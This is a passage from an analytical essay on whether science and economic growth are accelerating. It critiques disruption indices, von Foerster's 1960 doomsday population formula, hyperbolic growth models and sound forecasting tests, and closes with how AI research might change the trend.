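If a database is missing P's reference list, it doesn't link P to X and Y. All seven papers that cite P then seem to cite none of its sources, and the three that cite only X or Y drop out of the calculation. P's score rises from 0.3 to 7/7, or 1.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues argue that errors of this kind produced most of the decline. They found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had kept these out of Park and colleagues' graphs of the distribution, but they still counted towards the averages. In SciSciNet, a free database that Holst and colleagues used in place of the original, 97% of the papers scoring 1 had no recorded references. They checked the original documents for samples of 100 papers and 100 patents,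 and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references.

Such entries become rarer over time, which is enough to pull the average down. Without them, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank considerably for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) blame SciSciNet in their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They estimate that a fifth of the works they could match in the critics' sample are editorials, obituaries, reviews and books rather than research. The books include 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* series. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked, 48 were also in Web of Science, the database used for the original result, and 45 of those had proper reference lists there.

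They also removed every paper without references from the critics' data and still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. In their own data, adjusted for such papers with the critics' statistical model, the index fell by 0.082, nearly the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

This answers the claim that nothing is left of the decline, but the remaining decline is much smaller than the original one. The first graphs showed the index falling by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, about four to six times the remaining decline, although the two calculations don't adjust for the same things. The percentile figure also makes the decline sound bigger than it is, because most papers score close to zero and a tiny change in the index moves a paper past many others.

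Nature published the criticism and the reply together on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title, from data errors being "the hidden drivers" of the decline to errors that "can partially drive" it. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, nevertheless announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but added that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, Park's business school, announced that a large decline remains. The Economist concluded that the matter "remains moot". Missing references probably exaggerated the decline a good deal without creating all of it.

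### Longer reference lists

The index has another problem that better records can't fix. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) reports that the average article in Nature listed 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. When authors cite more widely, well-known older papers collect more citations. If ten extra papers cite X but not P, P's score falls from 3/10 to 3/20, though P is no less original. After controlling for reference-list length, Petersen and colleagues found that disruptiveness rose slightly between 2005 and 2015.

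Park and colleagues answer with a version of the index that leaves out papers citing only X or Y. This version still declines in the real data but stays flat when a computer shuffles the citations at random. That is a good reply to the objection that longer reference lists lower the index by arithmetic alone. Petersen and colleagues object that even this version is affected by habits such as self-citation, which increase the number of papers that cite both P and its sources.

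*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are among the co-authors, so it is not a neutral assessment. Many of the studies also use the same family of citation indices and would share its faults, which makes the total weaker evidence than it looks.

Studies that don't rely on citations are more useful. One, based on the text of American patents, found that average disruptive potential had dropped to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found that disruptiveness also declined in Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints. The decline isn't universal, though. Disruptiveness rose in fetal surgery, in AI research after 2014 and among information-technology patents after 2008.

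### Chollet's model

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), Chollet explains how exponentially growing effort could produce only linear progress. He argues that within a field, each major discovery multiplies the effort needed for the next. For example, the first might take 10 research careers, the second 20 and the third 40. If the number of researchers doubles every 25 years and the first discovery takes 25 years, each later one also takes 25 years.

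*The Singularity is not coming* describes a simulation of a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random importance and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total importance within that limit. On average, the total is 801 for the first researcher, 310 for the second and 246 for the third, because early researchers take the important discoveries that require little effort.

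A square-root rule fits Chollet's simulated totals much better than the exponential decline he describes. If the field's total grows with the square root of the number of researchers so far, it should reach 1,133 after two researchers and 1,387 after three. The simulated totals are 1,111 and 1,357. In an exponential decline, each researcher's achievement would fall by the same share at every step, but the second researcher achieves 39% as much as the first, and the third 79% as much as the second.

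With a square root, quadrupling the number of researchers who have ever worked in a field doubles its total progress. Exponentially growing effort therefore still yields exponential progress, at half the growth rate, until the pool of discoveries runs low. In Chollet's example, about 50 researchers could make all 100 discoveries, so his simulation predicts a boom followed by a halt. Linear progress follows only from his verbal premise that each discovery multiplies the effort needed for the next.

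Chollet later added a note to the essay, citing Collison and Nielsen's survey as data that support his hypothesis. The physics results fit the hypothesis loosely, but the scores for chemistry and medicine don't fall. A ranking also can't show that progress was linear.

### New fields

Some discoveries make others possible, so the pool of discoveries isn't fixed. Nobody could improve the transistor before it existed. Chollet accepts this, but he argues that discoveries of this kind also come from a finite pool and have less and less impact, so the supply of new discoveries grows only linearly. This again assumes a limited pool, this time of the discoveries that make others possible, and he offers no data for it.

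Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, mapped which scientific concepts appear together in 34 million papers from 1900 to 2020 to find papers that open new areas of research. Before 1994, for example, only a chain of intermediate topics connected computer analysis of DNA with a well-known puzzle about routes through a network. Then Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a case of the puzzle. His paper linked the two topics directly, closing the chain into a loop around unexplored connections, which researchers started to fill in about two years later.

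Only 0.84% of papers open a gap like this. The number published each year has almost certainly risen since 1930, although their share of all papers rose until about then and has declined since. The yearly number of all papers has grown more than a hundredfold since 1930, and the share can't have fallen nearly that much, because most of the papers behind the 0.84% average are recent. The declining share seems to support Chollet, but the rising number makes a strictly fixed pool hard to defend. These figures don't measure whether today's gaps are as valuable as those of 1930.

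Fields don't always get harder from the start. Research productivity in cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell. In August 2012, Chollet described AI as a field of slow, linear growth, shortly before deep learning transformed it.

New fields have not appeared fast enough to keep research productivity from falling. Bloom and colleagues considered whether inventors could offset diminishing returns within steam power, electricity or semiconductors by moving to new fields. If they could, research productivity would hold steady for the economy as a whole, because TFP includes the gains from new industries, but it fell 41-fold.

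### Rising difficulty and total progress

These results weaken the argument that knowledge must be accelerating because science is growing. American research effort grew by 4.3% a year from the 1930s, but research productivity fell by 5.1% a year, so the extra researchers didn't quite keep TFP growth steady. If research productivity had stayed constant, TFP growth would have risen 23-fold. The same caution applies to the worldwide growth in scientists and papers, although nobody has measured worldwide research productivity over the period since the nineteenth century.

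Nor is it safe to infer that progress is slowing because each discovery takes more resources. In *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, Arbesman (2009) studied three kinds of discovery by measuring the things found rather than the people looking for them. He assumed that big asteroids and mammals are easier to find than small ones, and light chemical elements easier than heavy ones.

| | Ease of discovery halves every | Number found |
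|---|---|---|
| Minor planets, mostly asteroids | 28 years | roughly exponential growth |
| Mammal species | 27 years | steady, about 250 a decade |
| Chemical elements | 93 years | steady, about 4 a decade |

The exponential fits the asteroids closely and the other two only loosely. Size is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Most mammals are small, as Arbesman notes, so the average size of newly discovered species may have fallen because most of those left to find were small. He also has no figures for effort, so he can't say how much each discovery took.

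The ease of discovery declined at almost the same rate for asteroids and mammals, but the number of asteroids found grew exponentially while the number of mammals found grew steadily. Small asteroids vastly outnumber large ones, so each improvement in telescopes brought many more within reach than the previous improvement had. Astronomers found asteroids faster and faster, even as the typical find became smaller and harder to see.

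## How a claim of acceleration should be tested

In November 1960 the journal Science published a forecast that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, the earliest for the time of Christ, from sources such as encyclopaedias and almanacs. The predicted date has now passed, so anyone can compare the forecast with what happened, which is not yet possible for most predictions of a singularity.

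Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gave the curve as

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. This is a hyperbola like the one in the first section, with an exponent of 0.99 instead of 1. The estimates differed from it by about 7% on average, and the date of the singularity had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way.

They tried this shape because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food instead, so their numbers follow a logistic curve and level off.

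The formula also gives the doubling time. The population doubles when the denominator halves, which happens when the time left before the singularity falls to 2^(−1/0.99), or 49.65%, of its earlier value. Each doubling therefore takes just over half of the time left. Under the formula, the doubling time was 34 years in 1960 and about five months by the end of 2025.

### When the forecast failed

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' current estimates.

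| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026 (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

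The 2026 retrospectives give different dates for the formula's failure. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), puts it around 1993, when the population began to fall behind the formula. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. I calculate that it fell behind at almost exactly that point. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) reports that the formula tracked the population closely only until the late 1970s, and that the link between population size and growth rate was already weakening in the mid-1960s.

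These dates are compatible because they refer to different things. In 1970 the formula implied growth of 1.7% a year, and the population was growing by about 2.1%. By 1990 the formula implied 2.7%, but actual growth had dropped to about 1.7%. The growth rates crossed around 1975, but the total took almost twenty more years to fall below the curve because the population had got about 13% ahead of it. The total was close to the curve in 1993 because it was crossing it, so the agreement doesn't count as a success for the formula.

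Demographers disliked the forecast from the start. They pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes, according to the Science news report excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). This does rule out an infinite population, but the formula did not break the nine-month limit until the spring of 2025, after decades of being badly wrong. The public health expert Harold Dorn wrongly predicted that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable. TechSpot notes that the formula did better in the 1960s and 1970s than conventional forecasts, which kept underestimating population growth.

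### A joke with a serious point

The exact day, Friday 13 November 2026, was a joke. The best estimate, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, but the margin of error runs from 2021 to 2032. The New York Times reported that von Foerster had searched the centre of that span for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was also von Foerster's birthday. In another joke, von Foerster's paper runs the formula backwards to when the population was one person, "Adam", and places him about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

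Von Foerster and his coauthors also did not expect the population to become infinite. Their subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia, and they end by discussing a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat that would hold the population at a chosen level. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), MacEachern reads the paper as an argument for deliberately lowering the birth rate. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Rocha reports from conversations with von Foerster that von Foerster also wanted to show that it is hopeless to apply an unchanging model to a system that can regulate itself.

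Rocha was replying to the economist Javier Birchenall, who treats the failure as a warning about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances" in a Science commentary quoted by Slashdot. Rocha thinks Birchenall missed the joke, and he is probably right about von Foerster's intentions. But Birchenall's warning applies to the formula even if it was meant as a joke, and many people have since fitted hyperbolas seriously.

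Cohen complains that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the formula but a bit unfair to the paper, which called for cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. According to Mapping Ignorance, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

### Why two thousand years of data did not help

Von Foerster and colleagues' population curve fitted two millennia of data with an average error of 7%, but it failed within decades of publication. They thought their extrapolation was safe because it extended only 4% beyond their last observation in calendar time. But on their curve the population had doubled only about five times since the time of Christ, and it would double infinitely many times in the remaining 4%. They were extending the formula far beyond any population size or growth rate they had data for.

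They also argued that, with the evidence available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. All three rulers lived before the behaviour that generated the curve changed, so these apparently successful out-of-sample tests could not have shown how the formula would cope with the change.

Even if the singularity is moved to 2032, the latest date within the margin of error, and the other constants are left alone, the formula gives almost 15 billion people for 2020, nearly twice the real number. The margin only covers uncertainty about the date if the hyperbola is the right shape, and the main risk is that it is the wrong shape.

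Even the formula's good fit to the past was partly luck. It gives a population of 95 million for the year 1, but later estimates mostly range from 170 million to 300 million. No fitting method could have corrected this discrepancy in 1960.

### Setting up a fairer test

Anyone testing for acceleration should choose the measure and the period before looking at the results, because the starting date can change the answer even when the calculation is correct. In the figures for scientific papers given earlier, the growth rate rises by about three-quarters, from 2.87% to 5.08%, if the period starts in 1675, but falls slightly, from 5.62% to 5.08%, if it starts in 1815.

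A hyperbola should be compared with an exponential as well as a straight line, because an exponential would usually fit better than the line too. But the comparison is biased against the exponential. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, growth is exponential when r equals 1 and hyperbolic when r is greater than 1. The best-fitting r can therefore never fit worse than an exponential on the data used to choose it. With noisy data, it will nearly always fit slightly better, even if the true growth was exponential.

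An out-of-sample test removes the flexible curve's built-in advantage. It fits each candidate curve to only the early part of the series, then compares how well each one predicts the rest. A curve that bends to fit noise in the early data tends to make worse forecasts.

It helps to repeat this test from many starting points, as Philippon did with productivity, because one success can be misleading. The exponential that Jones fitted to American income before 1930 was still accurate in 1987, and von Foerster's hyperbola looked accurate for over thirty years, so both would have passed a test made in 1990.

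The forecasts should also be scored on growth rates, not just totals. In 1990, von Foerster's formula was only about 6% off on world population, but its growth rate was already about 50% too high. A total includes all past growth, so a change in the trend can take a long time to show up in it. Cumulative counts of papers and species have the same problem.

### Errors that last for years

Standard formulas for the uncertainty of a fit assume that each year's error is independent of the last. This is rarely true in economics and science. A war, a boom or a new funding agency pushes a series off its trend for years, so a century of annual figures contains much less information than a hundred independent measurements.

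If a share ρ of each year's deviation carries over into the next, n years of data carry roughly as much information as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent observations. If ρ is 0.9, two centuries of annual figures are equivalent to only about eleven independent observations. A nearly perfect R², like the one Korotayev obtained for his lists of turning points, is therefore weak evidence.

The danger is greatest when deviations never fade. If a depression permanently lowers output, later growth starts from that lower level. It is then safest to analyse yearly growth rates, but even these can mislead. Suppose growth has always averaged 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points between individual years. Average growth in two successive half-centuries would differ by at least one point about a third of the time, by chance alone. Such differences would be even more common if good years tended to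 follow good years.

### Old figures that nobody measured

Most figures for the distant past are estimates, and many are interpolations. Suppose a historian has decent evidence of a country's population in 1500 and 1700, and fills in 1600 by assuming steady growth. In a table, the figure for 1600 looks as well founded as the other two. If someone then uses the table to test whether growth was steady, that figure will support steady growth because the historian assumed it.

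Evidence for a link between population and technology can be circular. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that faster-than-exponential growth could explain broad patterns in population going back about a million years. But, as TechSpot points out, early population estimates rest partly on assumptions about technology, land use and population density. If the estimates were made by assuming that better technology supported more people, they can't be independent evidence that it did.

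Adding population data up to 2023 also weakens the association Kremer found between population size and growth. These recent years are a tiny part of the million years covered, but they strongly influence the result because they contain the largest populations ever recorded. They should still be included, because they are the best-measured points and the closest to any future that the formula would be used to predict.

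An analyst should use only dates supported by evidence, give the older ones wider margins of error, and then repeat the test without them to see whether the result holds. The analyst should also check where one source takes over from another, as one does around 1810, where the number of scientific papers jumps.

### A break or a smooth rise

To tell a structural break from a smooth acceleration, the analyst has to look at growth rates between the endpoints of a series. A series with a break in 1870 might grow at a steady 0.5% a year until then and a steady 2% afterwards. If growth accelerated smoothly instead, the rate should also have risen within each period, from 1800 to 1870 and from 1870 to now.

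Breaks are easy to find by chance. For a date chosen in advance, a standard test statistic has to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the analyst tries every date in the middle 70% of the series and keeps the one with the highest statistic, the threshold rises to almost 9, as the econometrician Donald Andrews showed in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (1993). Allowing more breaks increases the risk of false findings, because enough straight segments can approximate any smooth curve. Each extra break should therefore have to improve the forecasts, not just the fit.

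Finally, the analyst should report every series tested, including those that show no acceleration. If someone tests twenty independent series at the 5% level and none of them accelerated, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have done so. Readers who see only that one can't know that nineteen others were tested.

### World output

The most careful defence of hyperbolic growth comes from work on world output. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Unlike von Foerster's formula, which has a single path with errors scattered around it, Roodman's model lets chance events change the path itself, so a lucky century leaves a larger economy that grows faster in the next. Running the model many times produces a distribution of possible futures.

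In Roodman's main estimate, the growth rate rises with output to the power of about 0.55, so each doubling of the economy multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Any exponent above 0 makes output infinite at a finite date, and the median date in his simulations was 2047. Roodman didn't believe that output would become infinite, but he took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than its recent steady growth suggests and could collapse as well as take off.

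This is a big improvement on von Foerster's method, but the growth rates still fit poorly. The table compares the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates up to 2003, and approximate official figures after 2019, with a smooth hyperbola that has Roodman's exponent and reaches infinity in 2047.

| Period | Hyperbola ending in 2047 | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
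| 1870–1913 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| 1973–2003 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2019–2025 | 7.3% | about 3% |

Growth exceeded the curve for a century, matched it for thirty years and has now fallen far below it. Roodman noticed the same pattern when he used his model to predict each observation from the earlier ones. Output grew faster than predicted after the industrial revolution and slower than predicted in recent decades. His model treats the shocks in different periods as independent, but such long runs of errors in the same direction suggest they aren't. The date is therefore more uncertain than the simulations indicate.

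As in von Foerster's case, the total had run ahead of the curve, so the forecast still looked reasonably accurate after the growth rate had stopped rising. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall since 2019, but not a gap of four percentage points a year.

The economist Robin Hanson found in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) that the same sort of data could instead be described by a few periods of steady exponential growth with abrupt changes between them. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industrialisation. On this view, the growth rate rises only at the transitions, so we should expect steady growth since the last one. Growth in recent decades has been slower than Hanson's last figure, however, at 3.2% a year, which doubles output in about 22 years.

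Hanson suggested that another transition might come within a century. If it shortened the doubling time as much as farming or industry did, the new doubling time would be between three weeks and three months. That forecast relies on only two earlier transitions, which is very little evidence. It is also hard to refute, because any period of steady growth can be interpreted as the period before the next transition. A fair test would need a deadline for the transition.

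Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that the data can support either account of the distant past. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he argues that figures for the millennia before the modern era are mostly guesses and don't give strong evidence that growth rose smoothly with the size of the economy. He accepts that growth increased greatly with industrialisation, but a single increase is compatible with a hyperbola, with Hanson's sequence, and with a one-off event.

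I find Garfinkel's criticism the most persuasive of the three. Roodman's curve and Hanson's sequence differ most clearly in what they imply about the periods between the great transitions, where the data are worst. The data since 1950 are good and show no sustained rise in the growth rate.

### A hyperbola fitted to AI

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a blog post from early 2026, is a useful exercise because its author deliberately made most of the possible mistakes and admitted to them. The post fits a hyperbola to each of five measures of progress in AI: scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models; the amount of text that a dollar buys; the gaps between major releases; the share of code that AI writes; and the yearly number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. It predicts a singularity on a Tuesday in 2034 and includes a countdown precise to the millisecond.

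Only one of the five series, the count of papers, produced that date. For each series, the author tried many possible singularity dates to see which fitted best. The other four had no best date. Their fit kept improving as the date moved further away, because a hyperbola with a very distant singularity is practically a straight line. Correcting three MMLU scores that a reader had identified as wrong therefore didn't change the date at all.

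The post deserves credit for honestly reporting all this instead of showing only the papers. But it estimates when the singularity will come using only the series that have one, which guarantees a date.

A worse problem is that the post never tests the hyperbola against an exponential. It rejects exponentials because they never reach infinity in finite time, which amounts to choosing the curve for its conclusion, and then compares hyperbolas with straight lines. A count of papers in a fashionable field could easily grow exponentially for several years and then level off, and this comparison would not detect it. The post also has no out-of-sample test, and its 95% confidence interval has the same weakness as von Foerster's margin of error, because it assumes that the growth is hyperbolic.

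Some of the series could not have shown a singularity. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so their curve has to flatten. The series for AI-written code has only two data points, and a hyperbola with two free constants can be made to pass through any two points.

The post's main conclusion, that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement accelerates, also has a flaw that the author doesn't mention. The analysis used the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar, so a straight line means exponential improvement. The author is right about the papers, though, because a count of papers that use a particular word measures how much researchers are talking about something. That count can rise sharply without any change in what machines can do.

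### A test for science since 1800

Testing whether science has accelerated since 1800 would take several series, since no single one measures knowledge. They should record results rather than effort, which rules out numbers of scientists and research budgets. They should also keep the same definition for as long as possible, which rules out raw patent counts. Four of the series described earlier come close:

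- new chemical compounds reported each year, from 1800
- scientific papers, from 1815, using only databases that cover the whole period in the same way
- income per head in the richest countries, from 1820
- death rates in the country where women live longest, from 1840

A fifth proxy could be a list of discoveries scored by judges who don't know the dates, under the rules proposed in the section on turning points. Papers are the weakest of the five, but they are also the most popular, and if they were left out, readers might suspect it was because they showed an unwanted result.

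Researchers must also choose the unit of measurement before they run the test. For medicine, death rates are a better choice than years of life, which would bias the test towards finding a slowdown.

The analyst would fit five shapes to each series up to 1950: a straight line, an exponential, an exponential with one break, a logistic, and the curve dA/dt = kA^r with r above 1. The analyst would use each fit to forecast the next ten years, then add the actual data for those years, refit the shapes and forecast the following ten, and so on up to 2019. The test should exclude later data because language models have made papers much easier to write, and research by AI might have changed the trend itself.

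Four outcomes would be worth distinguishing.

| Outcome | Growth rate | Best forecasts after 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | The same before and after 1950, within the margin of error | A single exponential |
| One break | Two levels, flat on each side of one date | An exponential with a break |
| Continuing acceleration | Rising before 1950 and still rising after it | The curve with r above 1 |
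| Slowdown | Falling after 1950 | A straight line or a logistic |

Even a slowdown could count as acceleration in the weak sense, but only continuing acceleration in most of the series would support a finite-time singularity. If the trends in compounds and death rates differed, they would support conclusions about each of those measures, but not about science as a whole.

This test could detect a singularity in the near future but not a distant one. On a simple hyperbola that ends in 2050, the growth rate would have been 0.4% in 1800, 1% in 1950 and 3.2% in 2019, a rise steep enough to detect easily. If r were only 1.1, the growth rate of a series that grew 19-fold after 1950, as the yearly number of new compounds did, would have risen by about a third, which a couple of unusually good decades could also produce.

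The test can no longer follow the rule of choosing data series before knowing the results. Researchers have already plotted most of these series, so anyone who selects them now has a fair idea of what the test will find. The only complete solution is to publish forecasts first and wait for new data to check them against.

Ten years of new data could be enough to distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth. Suppose a series now grows by 4.4% a year, the long-run rate for new compounds. If growth is exponential, the series will be 1.54 times its present size in ten years. If it follows a simple hyperbola with the same growth rate today, it will be 1.76 times its present size in ten years and become infinite in 23. The two forecasts differ by less than 3% after five years, which is too little to tell them apart, but by 14% after ten. A series that ended up well above both would suggest a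 new break in the trend, and research done by machines would be the obvious possible cause.

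## Whether research by machines changes the trend

Growth becomes hyperbolic only if progress speeds up further progress strongly enough. This happens in Kremer's 1993 model of population, which assumes that everyone has a small chance of thinking of something useful and that ideas take almost no effort to copy. A larger population therefore improves technology faster. Better technology also feeds more people, who have more ideas, and each round of the cycle takes less time than the last.

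Kremer used a natural experiment to test whether larger populations invent more. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If so, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had ships that could cross oceans, and the Americas had farming and cities. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, Tasmanians did so with fewer tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The pattern is striking, but five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

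### The idea-production equation

Economists often describe the production of ideas with the equation

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^φ,

where A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, doubling their number doubles the speed of progress, and if they duplicate one another's work it is lower. The exponent φ (phi) measures the effect of what people already know. It is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if the easy ones have gone.

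Whether growth slows, stays exponential or runs away depends on φ and on what happens to L:

| | L is fixed | L grows at n% a year | L is proportional to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ below 1 | Growth rate falls towards zero | Exponential growth, eventually at λn/(1 − φ)% a year | Hyperbolic if λ + φ is above 1, exponential if it equals 1, slowing if it is below 1 |
| φ equal to 1 | Exponential growth | Growth rate rises forever, but A is finite at every date | Hyperbolic growth |
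| φ above 1 | Hyperbolic growth | Hyperbolic growth | Hyperbolic growth |

Take λ = 1 and φ = ½, and start with a stock of 1 that grows by 1% in its first year.

| Researchers | Stock after 100 years | Growth rate by then | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 2.25 | 0.67% | Keeps slowing |
| Number grows by 0.5% a year | 2.72 | 1% | Stays at 1% |
| Number grows in proportion to the stock | 4 | 2% | Infinite after 200 years |

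Ideas are equally hard to find in all three histories. Only the supply of researchers differs, so a society could move from steady growth to runaway growth even if the difficulty of science stayed the same. In Kremer's basic model, λ and φ both equal 1 and population grows with technology. The speed of progress is then proportional to A², which gives the hyperbola from the first section.

### How falling birth rates cut the loop

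The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued in Slate Star Codex's *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) that this loop ran for thousands of years and then stopped. He credits most of the ideas to Paul Christiano. The world economy's doubling time shrank for most of history, but Alexander says it stopped shrinking around 1960, about when von Foerster published the population forecast that later failed. He attributes this to couples beginning to have fewer children than they could afford to feed. Until then, extra wealth had led to more food and then more people, some of whom became inventors. Because "tractors can't invent things", as he puts it, industry could use machines to replace the missing workers but not the missing inventors.

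The date slightly oversimplifies the change. World population growth did not peak until the late 1960s, and American income per head had grown at a fairly steady rate since 1870. Alexander himself thinks Britain left the hyperbolic path around 1900.

The number of researchers also kept rising after the loop broke, because a larger share of the population went into research. In the equation, once L grows at a steady rate and no longer rises with A, growth becomes exponential if φ is below 1. American incomes have grown roughly exponentially.

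### Turning money into researchers

Alexander thought AI could restore the loop, because money would buy computers and the computers would do research. This would work even if the machines were not much more intelligent than people, as long as their number grew with the economy. L would then depend on A again.

That produces runaway growth only if λ + φ is above 1. Bloom and colleagues' figures on research productivity allow a rough check. American TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell 41-fold. If λ is 1, then 3^(φ − 1) = 1/41, so φ is about −2.4 and λ + φ is about −1.4. On those figures, growth would not even stay exponential if the number of researchers rose in proportion to TFP.

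The result for computer chips is the opposite. Their density rose about 3 million-fold while research productivity fell 18-fold, so φ is about 0.8 and λ + φ is 1.8. If the number of chip researchers had been proportional to chip density, the growth rate of density would have kept rising. The result therefore depends heavily on the unit used to measure A. For AI that improves itself, the relevant unit is the amount of research a given computer can do, and nobody has a long data series for that.

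In a stronger version of Alexander's argument, machines do all the work in the economy, including building more machines. Better technology then raises the percentage rate at which machines multiply, so the number of researchers grows faster than exponentially. In a simple model of this kind, A becomes infinite at a finite date even if φ is well below zero, though rising difficulty delays that date. The model assumes that nothing else runs short, but a fixed supply of energy or land could stop the runaway growth, as could one essential task that only people can do.

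Experiments are the most obvious bottleneck. If a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and the other half on waiting for results, making the first half instantaneous would only double the pace. A drug trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years if a machine designed the drug. AI companies need computing power to test their ideas, and producing ideas faster doesn't give them more of it. Faster researchers can partly compensate by choosing better experiments, but it isn't clear how much this helps.

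Adoption further delays a discovery's effect on incomes. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI and its effects on society, argued in November 2026 that the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capability. Their argument is a good reason to expect AI to affect productivity slowly, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress in AI itself, because an AI company can adopt its own inventions at once.

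### Mathematics in 2026

If machines speed up any science early, it should be mathematics, because mathematicians don't have to wait for patients or build laboratories, and a computer can check a finished proof.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the significant zeros of a certain function, which determine how the prime numbers are spread out, lie on a single line. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had improved a decades-old result on how many of these zeros lie on the line. An employee who was not a mathematician had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model, according to *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the whole hypothesis. According to Bauschard,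 Alpöge says the method also covers a more general version, and the specialist Brian Conrey says the proof may be the biggest thing ever to happen in mathematics.

In the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI posted separate proofs, five hours apart, of the 47-year-old conjecture that two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, are different. Computers can evaluate polynomials in VP with relatively few additions and multiplications. The proofs show that some polynomials in VNP, though easy to describe, cannot be evaluated so efficiently. Two proofs so close together are less likely to come from a single lucky run, and suggest that more than one model could settle such problems.

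Prize problems give an idea of how the pace has changed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, and mathematicians solved one in the next 26 years. Between September and November 2026, AI solved two more, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow and the Riemann hypothesis. At the old rate, two solutions would have taken about fifty years.

The best series is the record for multiplying large matrices, because its definition has stayed the same since 1969. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows roughly as n^ω, and the record is the lowest upper limit on ω that anyone has proved. METR gives it as 2.8074 in 1969, 2.3755 in 1990 and 2.3713 in 2024. In August METR found no sign of acceleration. Then in October OpenAI published a proof that ω is at most 2.25, a drop about 29 times as large as the total drop from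 1990 to 2024. Bauschard writes that independent mathematicians have since written up and extended the argument.

The improvement was still smaller than the fall in the exponent between 1969 and 1990, so progress of this size has precedent. It also has little direct effect on AI, even though matrix multiplication is the basic operation of modern models, because methods with the best known exponents usually save time only on matrices far larger than anyone uses.

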